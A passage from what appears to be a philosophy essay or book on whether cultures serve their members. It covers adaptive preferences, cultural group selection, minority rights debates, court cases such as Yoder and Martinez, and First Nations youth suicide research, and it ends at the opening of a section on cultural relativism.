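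Uma Narayan's "Minds of Their Own" (2002) discusses the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi Muslim community in Delhi, who veil and live largely in seclusion. They resent the limits on their movements and education, but they also value veiling as a mark of modesty and of their families' standing. Narayan thinks they bargain with patriarchy, knowing fairly well what they give up and what they get, and that it is wrong to treat them as dupes or as prisoners who merely submit. A Pirzada woman who says she prefers to veil may mean that it is her best choice given how her relatives and neighbours will react. To learn whether she approves of the custom, one also has to ask what she would choose if they reacted differently.

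Donald Bruckner went further in 2009 and defended many adaptive preferences as rational. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up the cello, and comes to prefer it, is being sensible. Continuing to long for racing would have made him miserable without helping him run. People with disabilities often say that their lives go well, and others are too quick to dismiss this as adaptation, though those who live with a disability usually know more about it. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal of an adaptive preference to decide whether it is good or bad. He concedes that some kinds of reflection are inadequate, but thinks that requiring full information would be too demanding.

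*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if adaptive preferences are bad, it is not because they are adaptive. This seems right about the worst cases. A woman who has learned to want little food is badly off because she is undernourished, and she would be just as undernourished if she had always had a small appetite. But the history of a preference still matters to anyone who uses approval as evidence. If women would say they were content with their rations whether or not they had enough to eat, their saying so is not evidence that they have enough.

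Theories based on happiness or desire are most vulnerable to this problem. But LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that the capability approach can have it too, when people's desires help to determine which capabilities count. If the public discussion Sen calls for included only women who had learned to expect little, they might give their own freedom a very low weight.

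### When the culture has shaped its judges

All these tests rely on people's reflection, and people reflect with values they have mostly learned from their culture. If a village teaches that courage matters more than a long life, a man may learn the rite's death rate, its history and who profits from it, and still approve of it as warmly as before. A culture could therefore pass these tests by shaping the people who judge it, and it would score better the more thoroughly it shaped them.

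Ng (2025), following Geuss, treats some circularity as unavoidable because people who criticise their own society belong to it, just as philosophers who examine the limits of reason have to use reason to do it. The sociologist Karl Mannheim went further. *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas* explains that he thought people's social groups condition how they think as well as what they know. If this is true of everyone, including the critic, then pointing out that someone's thinking is socially conditioned no longer helps us decide whom to believe.

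People can learn their values from a culture and still disapprove of it. Sen considers societies that reserve certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skill. Living there makes the belief more likely but not inevitable, and some members reject it for reasons available to all of them. Hawaii's aristocrats had grown up with the food taboos they abolished. Most cultures teach several values, such as courage and care for children, and people can appeal to one value to criticise what is done in the name of another. Approval is least reliable as evidence that a culture is good for its members where the culture teaches them not to question it, or punishes them if they do.

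One remedy is to let people experience alternatives. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are those who know both, and the same could be said of two ways of life. Elster's work suggests that if people prefer the city while they live there and the country once they move, they are adapting to whatever they have. If those who have tried both keep preferring the country wherever they live, their preference probably reflects what they learned from the experience.

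Benjamin Franklin wrote in a 1753 letter that Native American children brought up by colonists would visit their relatives once and refuse to come back, while colonists captured young by Native Americans often returned to their captors after their families had ransomed them. The captives may have gone back to what they were used to, but that can't explain why the children left the colonists who had raised them. Still, Franklin was passing on anecdotes, and the children may have wanted their relatives more than their relatives' customs.

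This remedy assumes that people can get to know a second culture well without losing their ability to judge the first, and that they meet the second culture on fair terms. A mission school that beats pupils for speaking their own language exposes them to an alternative, but if they later prefer the missionaries' way of life, their preference will fail Williams's test.

A real right to leave is another remedy. People who can go elsewhere without too much hardship can reject their culture without winning an argument, and its leaders have some reason to treat them well. In Sen's terms, their breakdown position improves. But the right is of little use without money, a useful skill and somewhere that will take them in. It also assumes that people can recognise when they would be better off elsewhere, and they may have learned from their culture not to see this. Small children can't use the right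 at all, and for many adults, leaving means never seeing their parents again.

Departures can also raise a culture's approval rate without any change in its customs. Suppose that 700 of a community's 1,000 members approve of its customs and 300 do not. If 200 of the critics leave, 700 of the remaining 800 approve, and the approval rate rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent. Researchers who leave out former members may therefore mistake the loss of critics for success.

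The third remedy is to accept people's approval only if they have a minimum level of welfare, defined independently of what they approve of. This minimum might include enough food, safety from violence, and the freedom to hear about other ways of life and argue about them. Adopting this remedy means accepting that some things are good for people whether or not they endorse them, so approval is no longer the only standard. Hunger and fear often impair judgment, but that can't be the only reason for requiring the minimum, because many hungry people judge their situation well and their hunger is still bad for them.

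A minimum that covers only food, safety and free discussion is easy to defend in almost any culture, but it won't detect a custom that keeps women well fed and safe while teaching them that their ambitions count for less than their brothers'. A minimum that also required equal treatment would detect it, but would bring back the disputes about who writes the list, because some of these women would reject the addition. Under the shorter minimum, an evaluator has to accept a woman's judgment that her place is at home if she has enough to eat, has nothing to fear and knows how other women live.

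## Does the survival of a group show that its culture works?

People learn from their culture how to judge it, so their approval is weak evidence that it serves them. Survival looks like a more objective test, because whether people come through a drought or an invasion depends much less on what they think of their customs. If a people has lasted a thousand years, its customs can't have been fatal, but they may not have served it well. People may also mean quite different things when they say that a group has lasted.

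### Populations, organisations and traditions

A population survives as long as its members or their descendants are alive. An organisation, such as a clan or a state, survives as long as people keep acting together as its members. A tradition survives as long as somebody learns it, whoever that person's ancestors were.

The people of Egypt have outlived their language. They spoke Egyptian, whose last form is called Coptic, for about four thousand years, but gradually changed to Arabic after the Arab conquest in the seventh century. Coptic now survives mainly in church services, while Egypt has more people than ever. The Quaker tradition, by contrast, has done better than the group that began it. It started in seventeenth-century England, where membership has been falling for decades, but missionaries took it to Kenya in 1902, and Kenya now has several times as many Quakers as Britain. In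 Poland, only the state disappeared. Its neighbours divided up the last of it in 1795, but people went on speaking Polish, and Poland became a state again in 1918.

Each kind of survival matters to people for different reasons. An Egyptian farmer whose grandchildren spoke only Arabic may have been glad that they could trade more widely, or sorry that they couldn't follow the prayers. Neither reaction depends on whether his family line continued. Whether anyone should keep a tradition going for its own sake is a separate question, raised most often about minority cultures.

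### How competition could favour useful customs

Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were brave, obedient and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) argues that he was right about culture, though probably not about genes.

Courage helps a tribe but endangers its brave members. A man who hangs back in a raid shares in the victory and is less likely to die, so within each tribe the cowards do better. Courage can spread only if brave tribes gain enough over other tribes to offset the disadvantage to brave individuals.

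How much is enough depends on how the brave are distributed. Let F be the share of all the variation between people that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of brave men and cowards, and 1 if some groups are entirely brave and the others entirely cowardly. Let B be how much better a group does if all its members follow a custom than if none do, and C how much worse followers do than other members of their own group. The custom spreads if

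F × B > (1 − F) × C

B has to be more than 199 times as large as C if F is 0.005, but only more than 19 times as large if F is 0.05. Cultural differences between neighbouring peoples are about ten times as large as genetic ones, so a custom that helps the group is much more likely to spread than a gene that does.

Conformity helps explain why cultural differences between groups last. A refugee who joins another tribe brings his genes, but he soon picks up the customs of his hosts. Punishment also helps the differences last, because a coward who has to pay a fine or can't find a wife no longer does better than the brave. But punishment can uphold almost any custom, and Boyd and Richerson showed in a 1992 model that it can stabilise even one that benefits nobody. Conformity and punishment therefore preserve harmful customs as readily as useful ones, so any sorting between them has to come from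 competition between groups.

Sorting can happen in several ways. Some groups fail, and more successful ones take their land or absorb their members. People also copy successful neighbours or move to join them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that copying and migration can spread a custom without biological selection, since nobody has to die or have fewer children. Migration is probably the most closely connected with welfare, because people tend to go where they expect to live better. Copying is a less reliable sign of welfare, because harmful customs can spread the same way. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares their spread to that of a virus.

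### How often clans fail in New Guinea

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often groups fail. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) studied this in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, using ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. Turchin reports their main figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups went extinct in each 25-year generation, depending on the region, with a median of 16.7 per cent. The figure for clans among the Mae Enga of the highlands was 18 per cent.

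Extinction here seldom meant that everyone died. A clan that lost a war usually broke up, and most of its members survived by going to live with relatives in other clans. The language survived too, because those clans already spoke it.

At these rates, a custom that helps groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. A simplified calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose that one group in ten has a custom that protects it completely, that 16.7 per cent of the other groups fail in each generation, and that the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows in every generation by a factor of

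1 / (1 − 0.167) = 1.2

For nine groups in ten to have the custom, this ratio must rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. That takes about 24 generations, or 600 years. If the custom only halves the risk of failure, it takes 46 generations, or 1,150 years. At the lowest rate in the records, even complete protection would take about 6,800 years.

So the failure of groups can't have done much to test a custom that is only two or three centuries old, and it may not have tested many older customs either. The New Guinea records show that selection had an opportunity to work, but Richerson and colleagues admit that the records contain little information about which customs the winners had, so they don't show what selection favoured.

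Turchin adds that New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that whole language groups very rarely drive one another out. The wars that destroy clans are mostly between clans that speak the same language and presumably share most of their customs. If every clan in a valley takes revenge for every killing, the custom of revenge survives whichever clan wins.

### Other reasons why groups last

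The anthropologist Christopher Hallpike lived among the Tauade of Papua New Guinea in the early 1970s and came to doubt that a custom must have some advantage to last. In *The Principles of Social Evolution* (1986), he argued that many different ways of life work well enough in small societies with simple technology. The most common customs may be the easiest to think of or practise, and may last because they face little competition. *The Author*, a profile of Hallpike, calls this "the survival of the mediocre". The Tauade were extremely violent, but Hallpike found no shortage of land or other material cause for their wars. Their great feasts, at which they slaughtered pigs, used up resources and made rivalries worse.

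It is hard to prove that a custom has no benefit. For example, a Tauade group that gave up revenge while its neighbours kept it might have made itself an easy target. But revenge would then have helped each group only because the others practised it, and all of them would have been safer if they could have stopped together. Competition favours whatever helps a group against its rivals, and this can leave every group worse off. The Mae Enga survived as a people, although the ethnographer Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of their men died from causes related to war.

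Other groups last because they meet no rivals. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) argues that small, isolated societies tend to lose complex technology, since a skill that only a few people have can easily die with them. The paper calls this the Tasmanian effect, after Tasmania, whose people were cut off from the rest of Australia for thousands of years. A group may therefore last for a very long time while its skills decline.

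Luck matters too, particularly when groups are small. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* describes a simulation in which cultural traits have no effect on anyone's survival. Frequent extinctions of local groups left little cultural variety and slowed change, much as more accurate copying would. The same tools could therefore persist across a wide region for thousands of years because their makers happened to belong to the groups that survived, though an archaeologist might suppose that the tools were the best available.

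Sometimes we know which custom helped a group to win. The Nuer and the Dinka are cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan. In both, a groom's family gives cattle to the bride's, but Richerson and colleagues report the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's finding that the Nuer version held together larger tribes. The Nuer could therefore put more men in the field, and they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This is good evidence that the custom served the Nuer in war, but it isn't evidence that Nuer brides or young herders lived better or worse than Dinka ones. Many Dinka joined Nuer tribes, but the Dinka survived as a people and are still the larger of the two.

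A group can also succeed militarily while most of its members live badly. Waring and Wood argue in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* that organised groups tend to spread even when this lowers the average fitness of their members. They point out that well-armed farming states took over most of the world, although the first farmers were less healthy than foragers.

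Sparta had the most feared army in Greece for nearly two centuries. Its citizens could train for war full time because helots, whom the Spartans had conquered and tied to the land, grew their food. Herodotus says that seven helots went with each Spartan citizen to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. His figures may be too high, but helots certainly far outnumbered citizens. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once invited the helots who had fought best to come forward and be freed, and then secretly killed about 2,000 of them. Thebes defeated Sparta in 371 BC and soon afterwards freed the helots of Messenia, the region to Sparta's west, but those nearer Sparta stayed in bondage much longer. By then the number of citizens had also fallen. Herodotus put it at about 8,000 in 480 BC, and Aristotle, writing in the following century, said it had dropped below 1,000.

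For generations, Sparta's organisation survived while its citizen population collapsed and most of the people under its rule lived in servitude. *Sick Societies* treats widespread suffering as a malfunction in itself, and by that standard Sparta had failed long before the Thebans invaded. The helots should count even though a Spartan might have said they weren't members of the group, because winners who decide who belongs can always leave out the people who suffer for the group's success.

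### The argument from long-tested custom

Defenders of survival as a standard can argue, as defenders of fitness do, that no other good is possible without it. As with fitness, this is a reason to want enough of it, but not a reason to prefer whichever of two secure societies will last longer.

They can also say that old customs may contain knowledge that nobody can put into words. In parts of the Americas, cooks traditionally add wood ash to maize. Ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that people can't otherwise get from the grain. Without niacin, people develop pellagra, which causes sores, dementia and often death. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. Europeans adopted maize without the treatment, and pellagra became common among poor people who ate little else, first in Spain and northern Italy and later in the American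 South. A reformer who told the cooks to stop using ash unless they could justify it would have made their families ill.

The economist Friedrich Hayek applied this kind of reasoning to morals and property. *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (2025) reassesses his evolutionary theory of institutions. Hayek thought that people often kept to useful rules for mystical reasons, without understanding what the rules did, and that the groups that kept to them grew at the expense of others. We may therefore benefit from rules that none of us could have designed. But Hayek's test was growth in numbers, and rules that increase a group's population don't necessarily help its members live well.

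A custom's age is strongest as evidence that the custom works if groups with it competed for many centuries against groups without it, if it could plausibly have affected which groups failed, and if the conditions they faced still hold. Few customs clearly meet all three requirements. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the failure of groups once kept harmful culture in check, but that this selection has weakened. If he is right, that is a reason to trust recent customs less than old ones.

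The argument does support caution before abolishing a custom that nobody understands. Reformers can first find out what happened where people gave it up, or let a few villages try giving it up and resume it if things go wrong. Such a trial would have shown the value of the ash, since pellagra would have appeared in the villages that stopped using it. Once researchers understood what the ash did, people could also choose another source of niacin. But when a custom does known harm, it might have further hidden harms as easily as hidden benefits, and the people it injures continue to suffer while others investigate.

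Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, breaking the bones and often crippling the girls for life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the practice lasted because a girl with natural feet would find it hard to marry well as long as other families bound their daughters' feet. Reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In many places the custom then disappeared within a generation. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have since proposed that binding also kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, which earned money for the household until factory cloth became cheaper. If they are right, the custom had a use that many reformers overlooked, but that use would hardly have been a reason to continue it.

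## May a culture be kept alive at its members' expense?

Families that gave up footbinding kept their language, their religion and nearly everything else their parents had taught them. People who fear losing a whole language or religion have a harder problem, because they can save it only by bringing up children in it, and the children can't agree to this beforehand. Some may later wish they had grown up with something else. Liberal political philosophers, who start from the freedom and welfare of individuals, have argued since the late 1980s about how far a government or a minority's leaders may go to keep a culture alive.

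### French in Quebec

Most people in Quebec speak French, but they live among more than 300 million North Americans who mostly speak English. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defends the Quebec government's efforts to keep French alive. He describes one law that barred French speakers and immigrants, but not English-speaking Canadians, from sending their children to English-language schools. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and a third required commercial signs to be in French only. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the sign law, though it accepted that Quebec could require French alongside other languages. The province then re-enacted the sign law under a clause that lets legislatures override such rulings for a limited time.

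Taylor thinks these laws are meant to do more than keep French available to whoever wants to use it, as governments do with clean air. Quebec's governments also want to make sure that people will go on wanting to use French, so their policies "actively seek to create members of the community". He thinks a liberal society may do this if it protects fundamental liberties, such as free speech and due process, for everyone, including those who don't share the goal. He considers putting up a shop sign in the language of one's choice only a privilege, which a government may restrict for a strong reason.

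Habermas, in *Multiculturalism*, argues that governments can't conserve cultures as they conserve species, because a tradition continues only if each generation finds it convincing. A government could guarantee a tradition's survival only by taking away people's freedom to accept or reject it. Habermas still supports subsidies and self-administration for minorities. He thinks the state owes these to individuals because their identities depend on the communities they grew up in, whether or not anyone else admires their culture.

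Taylor's defenders can answer that no child chooses a first language, and somebody has to decide what language a school will use. A girl schooled in French can still learn English, move to Vancouver and never speak French again, so she keeps most of the freedom that Habermas wants for her.

The school law may even help the parents it restricts. Suppose a town has 1,000 French-speaking families. A family that switches to an English school gains 3 units of welfare from its child's better job prospects. But the switch also makes French slightly less useful, which lowers each other family's welfare by 0.01 units. Every family does better by switching, whatever the others do. But if all of them switch, each gains 3 units and loses 999 × 0.01 = 9.99, so each ends up about 7 units worse off. They would all have reason to vote for a law that kept them in French schools.

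Habermas could accept a law passed for this reason, because he allows citizens to write a shared idea of the good life into their laws if they don't privilege it at other people's expense. But this reason holds only while the families care this much about French. If each switch harmed the others by only 0.001, they would be better off giving up the language. The law also burdens an immigrant who wants her son to learn in English, even if French means nothing to her.

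### A culture to choose from

Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, defended minority cultures in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) without treating their survival as good in itself. He argued that people can't be free without options, and that they understand their options through a language and a set of shared practices. Fairness can require special rights for members of a minority because they may have to fight for the language and practices that the majority gets without trying.

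He meant what he called a societal culture, which offers ways of life in everything from school and work to religion and recreation. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* explains that he gives the strongest rights, including self-government, to national minorities with traditional claims to territory, such as Indigenous peoples. In his view, immigrants should get help to integrate without disadvantage.

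Kymlicka distinguished external protections, which shield a group from decisions made by outsiders, from internal restrictions, which the group imposes on its own members. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, shows why a minority may need external protections. A government can, without violating anyone's individual rights, encourage enough settlers to move into a minority's homeland to outvote the people who live there. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, expected settlers to swamp the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. To avoid being outvoted, a minority might reserve land for its own use or make newcomers wait before voting in local elections. Kymlicka calls it hypocritical to condemn such measures as illiberal, since Western countries limit immigration for the same reason.

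He mostly rejects internal restrictions, because a group that forbids its members to question their customs takes away the freedom that made their culture worth protecting. A culture can also survive a great change in its character. In the 1960s, many Quebeckers stopped going to church and the Catholic clergy lost control of most schools and hospitals, but French-speaking society continued.

Some measures protect a culture from outsiders and restrict its own members at the same time. If an Indigenous people owns its land in common, outsiders can't buy it, but members can't sell or mortgage their share either. Quebec's school law protects French from English by limiting French-speaking parents' choice of school.

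The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that people need one intact culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he accepted that every option gets its meaning from some culture, but denied that all of a person's options must get their meaning from the same culture. A woman in Toronto might practise yoga, read Russian novels and cook her grandmother's Jamaican recipes without her life being confused or shallow. Waldron also thought that cultures normally last by adapting, and that people who try to preserve a culture as it is prevent it from doing so.

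Kymlicka can point out that the woman reads her Tolstoy in English and learned yoga from a teacher who spoke English. She can borrow from so many cultures because her own language is secure, with schools and workplaces that use it. A Cree speaker whose school and clinic use only English lacks that security, and it is unfair to make him learn a new language to get what she has always had.

This is a good argument for protecting Cree while he is alive, but it doesn't show that his great-grandchildren must speak the language, since they could grow up just as secure in English. Taylor had already complained that Kymlicka's theory helps only existing people and can't justify securing a culture's survival indefinitely. Habermas would consider this an advantage. Monique Deveaux objects instead that arguments based on personal autonomy leave out minorities whose beliefs conflict with liberal ideals,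 though these minorities may need protection from outsiders as much as any others.

### Okin on women and group rights

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought Kymlicka's safeguards would miss much of the harm groups do to women. Kymlicka would deny special rights to a group that openly barred women from voting or going to school. But Okin (1998) points out in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that families often control girls at home, where it is hidden from judges. Belonging to a secure culture does little for a girl's self-respect if the culture teaches her that she is inferior.

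She cites Laurie Olsen's study of immigrants at a California high school. The boys tended to feel that they could choose between two cultures. The girls had to steer between them because their parents expected them to carry on the old one when they married and raised children. Many of the girls valued their roots but were distressed by the limits their families placed on them.

Minorities often ask for control over marriage, divorce and inheritance, which especially affect women. In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin describes an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after about forty years of marriage. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to judges from outside their community interpreting their law, and in 1986 parliament passed an act meant to reverse the ruling. The court later interpreted the act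 more generously to wives. In Israel, where Orthodox law governs divorce between Jews, a wife can't remarry until her husband grants her a bill of divorce, and some husbands demand money for it. As in Sen's account of households, a husband who can leave more easily than his wife has more power over her while they are together.

Okin's most controversial claim was that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture gradually became extinct or, preferably, reformed itself. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha objects to the common picture of minorities as abject subjects of their cultures of origin, and notes that patriarchal elders hold a similar view. Joining the majority doesn't guarantee a girl equality. She may still do most of the housework, and may also face racial prejudice without the support of people like her.

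Okin agrees that prejudice against a minority and the loss of its language can count in favour of protecting it. Her practical proposal is easier to accept than her remark about extinction. She argues that young women should be fully represented when a government negotiates special rights with a minority, because older women often enforce the rules that once restricted them.

### Kukathas on leaving groups alone

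The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks the state should neither support minorities nor reform them. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) summarises his position as holding that groups should get no special rights but may run themselves illiberally, and that members who dislike this can leave. In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas calls his view weak multiculturalism. Supporters of strong multiculturalism, by contrast, want governments to help minorities maintain their traditions.

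Kukathas (1998), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, argues that a liberal state should keep the peace under law and be indifferent to whether any group survives, splits or merges into the majority. Official recognition can cause trouble. In 1993 some immigrants to Australia from the former Yugoslavia asked to be recognized as Macedonians. Others who considered themselves of Macedonian descent objected, and violence increased when the government ruled on who could use the name.

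Okin accuses Kukathas of forgetting his own observation that a group's leaders and its ordinary members can have different interests. Kukathas accepts a custom if those who take part acquiesce in it, but a woman may acquiesce because she has no power or has learned to expect nothing better. If a family forces a daughter to marry, he would let a court annul the marriage at her request, but her family may prevent her from ever getting to court.

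Leaving can also be very expensive. The Hutterites, a Christian group, own their property in common. After a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled men who had turned to another church, the men claimed a share of the assets they had helped build. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension. The strongest argument for his tolerance of minority cultures is the record of governments that intervened. For about a century, Canadian officials sent Indigenous children to residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. Officials said the schools were for the children's good. That record is a reason not to let a government remake a minority's way of life, but a much weaker reason to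 oppose narrow measures, such as annulling forced marriages or giving people who leave a colony enough money to start again.

### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

In 1972 the US Supreme Court considered whether a religious minority could cut short its children's schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation and their own. They thought it would teach the children to compete and to value worldly success at the age when they should be learning farm work and housework among the Amish. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their community.

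The court decided for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little for children who were going to live as Amish. He also thought the state had not shown that those who left the Amish community would be unable to support themselves, since they had practical skills and habits of hard work.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the parents might not speak for their children. Of the three children, only Frieda Yoder had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas would have excused her father, but he wanted the courts to hear from the other two children before excusing theirs. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that the case contained no evidence that the parents and children disagreed.

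The parents gained, as did any children who wanted to start work at fourteen. The churches also gained, because they kept teenagers at home during the years when they might have made outside friends. Children who wanted more schooling lost, as did those who would later leave the community and look for jobs without a high school diploma. These children were also the least able to influence the case, since a girl of fourteen may not yet know that she will want to leave at twenty.

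Habermas cites *Yoder* when he says that even the Amish can last only if later generations are free to turn to other traditions. The ruling respects that freedom only if eight years of school are enough for a child to use it later. A child at a French school in Quebec gets a full education, so the Amish exemption restricts children more seriously than Quebec's school law does. Kukathas would leave the Amish alone, but he could also accept free schooling for adults who had left. They could then make up some of the education they missed, and no Amish child would have to attend high school.

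### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing tribe in New Mexico, and in 1941 she married a Navajo man. Under a rule the Pueblo had adopted in 1939, the children of a male member and an outsider became members, but the children of a female member and an outsider did not. The Martinez children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, but they couldn't vote in tribal elections, inherit their mother's home or claim a right to stay on the reservation after her death.

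Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give people within their jurisdiction equal protection of their laws. The Pueblo had adopted the rule as marriages to outsiders became more common and threatened to strain its land and resources. A trial court upheld the rule because membership was so important to the tribe's survival as a cultural and economic unit, but an appeals court reversed.

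In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled seven to one for the Pueblo, without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the 1968 act didn't let people bring such cases against tribal officials in federal court. The act's only federal remedy was habeas corpus, which lets people challenge their detention, so anyone with another complaint had to take it to the tribe's own institutions.

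The Pueblo's leaders gained control over membership, and tribes throughout the country gained protection from similar suits. Martinez, her children and other women who married outsiders bore the burden. The need to save land doesn't explain why they alone should bear it, because the children of men who married outsiders also used land. Admitting only children with two Santa Claran parents would have saved more land and treated the sexes equally, though it would have excluded more children.

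The Pueblo had a better argument about who should decide. Kymlicka explains that American Indians have good reason to distrust the Supreme Court, which had approved the seizure of their land and had never had an Indian member. He says many of their leaders accept the principles of individual rights but don't want that court to enforce them. He would prefer international bodies that could check both how tribes treat their members and how the United States treats the tribes.

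Kymlicka has also proposed that a liberal minority should define membership by integration into its culture, not by descent. In *Culture Constrains*, Janet Halley uses *Martinez* to show that this causes more problems in practice than he acknowledges. The Martinez children would almost certainly have passed his test. But to apply it, federal judges would have had to decide who was culturally Santa Claran, the kind of question the Pueblo least wanted them to answer.

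In 2012 members of the Pueblo voted in favour of admitting the children of women who marry outsiders. Reform from within avoided the objection to federal judges, but the vote came 34 years after the ruling.

### Youth suicide in British Columbia

The case for protecting minorities is stronger if a culture's continuity gives its members a benefit they could lose. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde looked for evidence of this in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998). First Nations are Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. Chandler and Lalonde thought that young people are more likely to kill themselves if they can't see themselves as the same person over time, and that seeing themselves this way is harder when their community has lost the connection between its past and its future.

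"Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations" (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) used official records from 1987 to 1992 to compare youth suicide rates in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. More than half had no youth suicides in that time, while some had extremely high rates. The paper also recorded which of six markers of "cultural continuity" each community had: a degree of self-government, a long-standing effort to secure title to its land, some control over its schools, some control over its health services, some control over its police and fire services, and facilities for cultural activities.

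Youth suicide rates tended to fall as the number of markers rose, from about 137 per 100,000 young people a year in communities with no markers to zero in those with all six. Self-government was associated with the largest difference.

Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde added a measure of language in *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (2007). The youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 in communities where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their Indigenous language, and about 97 per 100,000 in the others. Language helped to predict suicide rates even after the researchers accounted for the six earlier markers.

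These differences are very large, but many of the communities are small. In a village with 100 young people, a single suicide in five years gives an annual rate of 200 per 100,000. The researchers pooled communities, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If only 300 young people lived in the places with all six markers, we would expect about two suicides among them in five years even at the highest rate, and there would be none about one time in eight by chance. The decline across the intermediate groups is therefore better evidence than the absence of suicides in the communities with all six markers.

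Communities were also not randomly assigned self-government or a language. A community with more money, less alcohol abuse or fewer survivors of residential schools might find it easier to run a clinic, and might also have fewer suicides for those reasons. Grief after suicides may also make it harder for a community to organise anything, which would partly explain the missing markers. The studies compare communities rather than individuals, so they can't show whether the young people who died spoke their language less well than their neighbours did.

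Even if the link is causal, most of the markers, such as having a fire service, measure a community's control over its own affairs rather than how far it keeps its traditions. The results therefore fit Kymlicka's external protections better than internal restrictions, since a people can win back its land or run its own school without forbidding its members anything. They offer little support for a rule like Santa Clara's. When Chandler and Lalonde extended their work to 1993 to 2000, they also recorded how many women sat on each community's governing council, and youth suicide rates were lower where women held most of the seats.

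## Can a culture be judged by standards it does not share?

The US Supreme Court never said whether Santa Clara's membership rule was fair. Some people think no outsider could say, because every culture has its own idea of fairness and nobody can compare those ideas from a neutral position. If they are right, a judgment that a culture serves its carriers badly reflects only the values of the person making it.

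Anthropologists and philosophers call this view cultural relativism, but the name covers three claims:

- Moral codes differ deeply from one society to another (descriptive relativism).
- No moral code is correct apart from a culture, so a moral judgment can be true or justified only relative to some group's code (metaethical relativism).
- Outsiders ought not to judge people who live by another code, or interfere with them (normative relativism).

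People often treat these claims as steps in a single argument, but none of them follows from the one before.

Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. He then asked some Callatians, who ate their dead fathers, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies instead. Both groups were horrified. Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, point out that people have also disagreed about whether the earth is flat, and nobody concludes from this that it has no shape. When two societies disagree about right and wrong, one or both may be mistaken.

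Moral differences between cultures support metaethical relativism only if reasonable, well-informed people would go on disagreeing, and sometimes they would not. Rachels and Rachels imagine a hungry people who refuse to eat cows because a cow may contain a grandmother's soul. Their neighbours also object to eating grandmothers, so the two groups disagree only about whether cows can contain human souls. Inuit parents sometimes killed newborn babies because food was scarce and a mother, who nursed each child for about four years, could carry only one as the family moved. Parents gave babies up for adoption when they could. In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), the philosopher David Wong gives the relativists' reply that such explanations don't cover every dispute. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about eating animals, or about killing one innocent person to save a hundred.

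Metaethical relativism doesn't lead to tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that if moral truth varies between societies, the truth of "people ought to be tolerant" may vary too. It could be false in a society of conquerors. People who believe in universal moral truths can also have good reasons to leave others alone, such as the record of Canada's residential schools. In *Moral relativism* (1998), Wong defines normative relativism as forbidding both judgment and interference, but someone can think a custom is cruel without wanting a government to ban it.

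### From Benedict to Geertz

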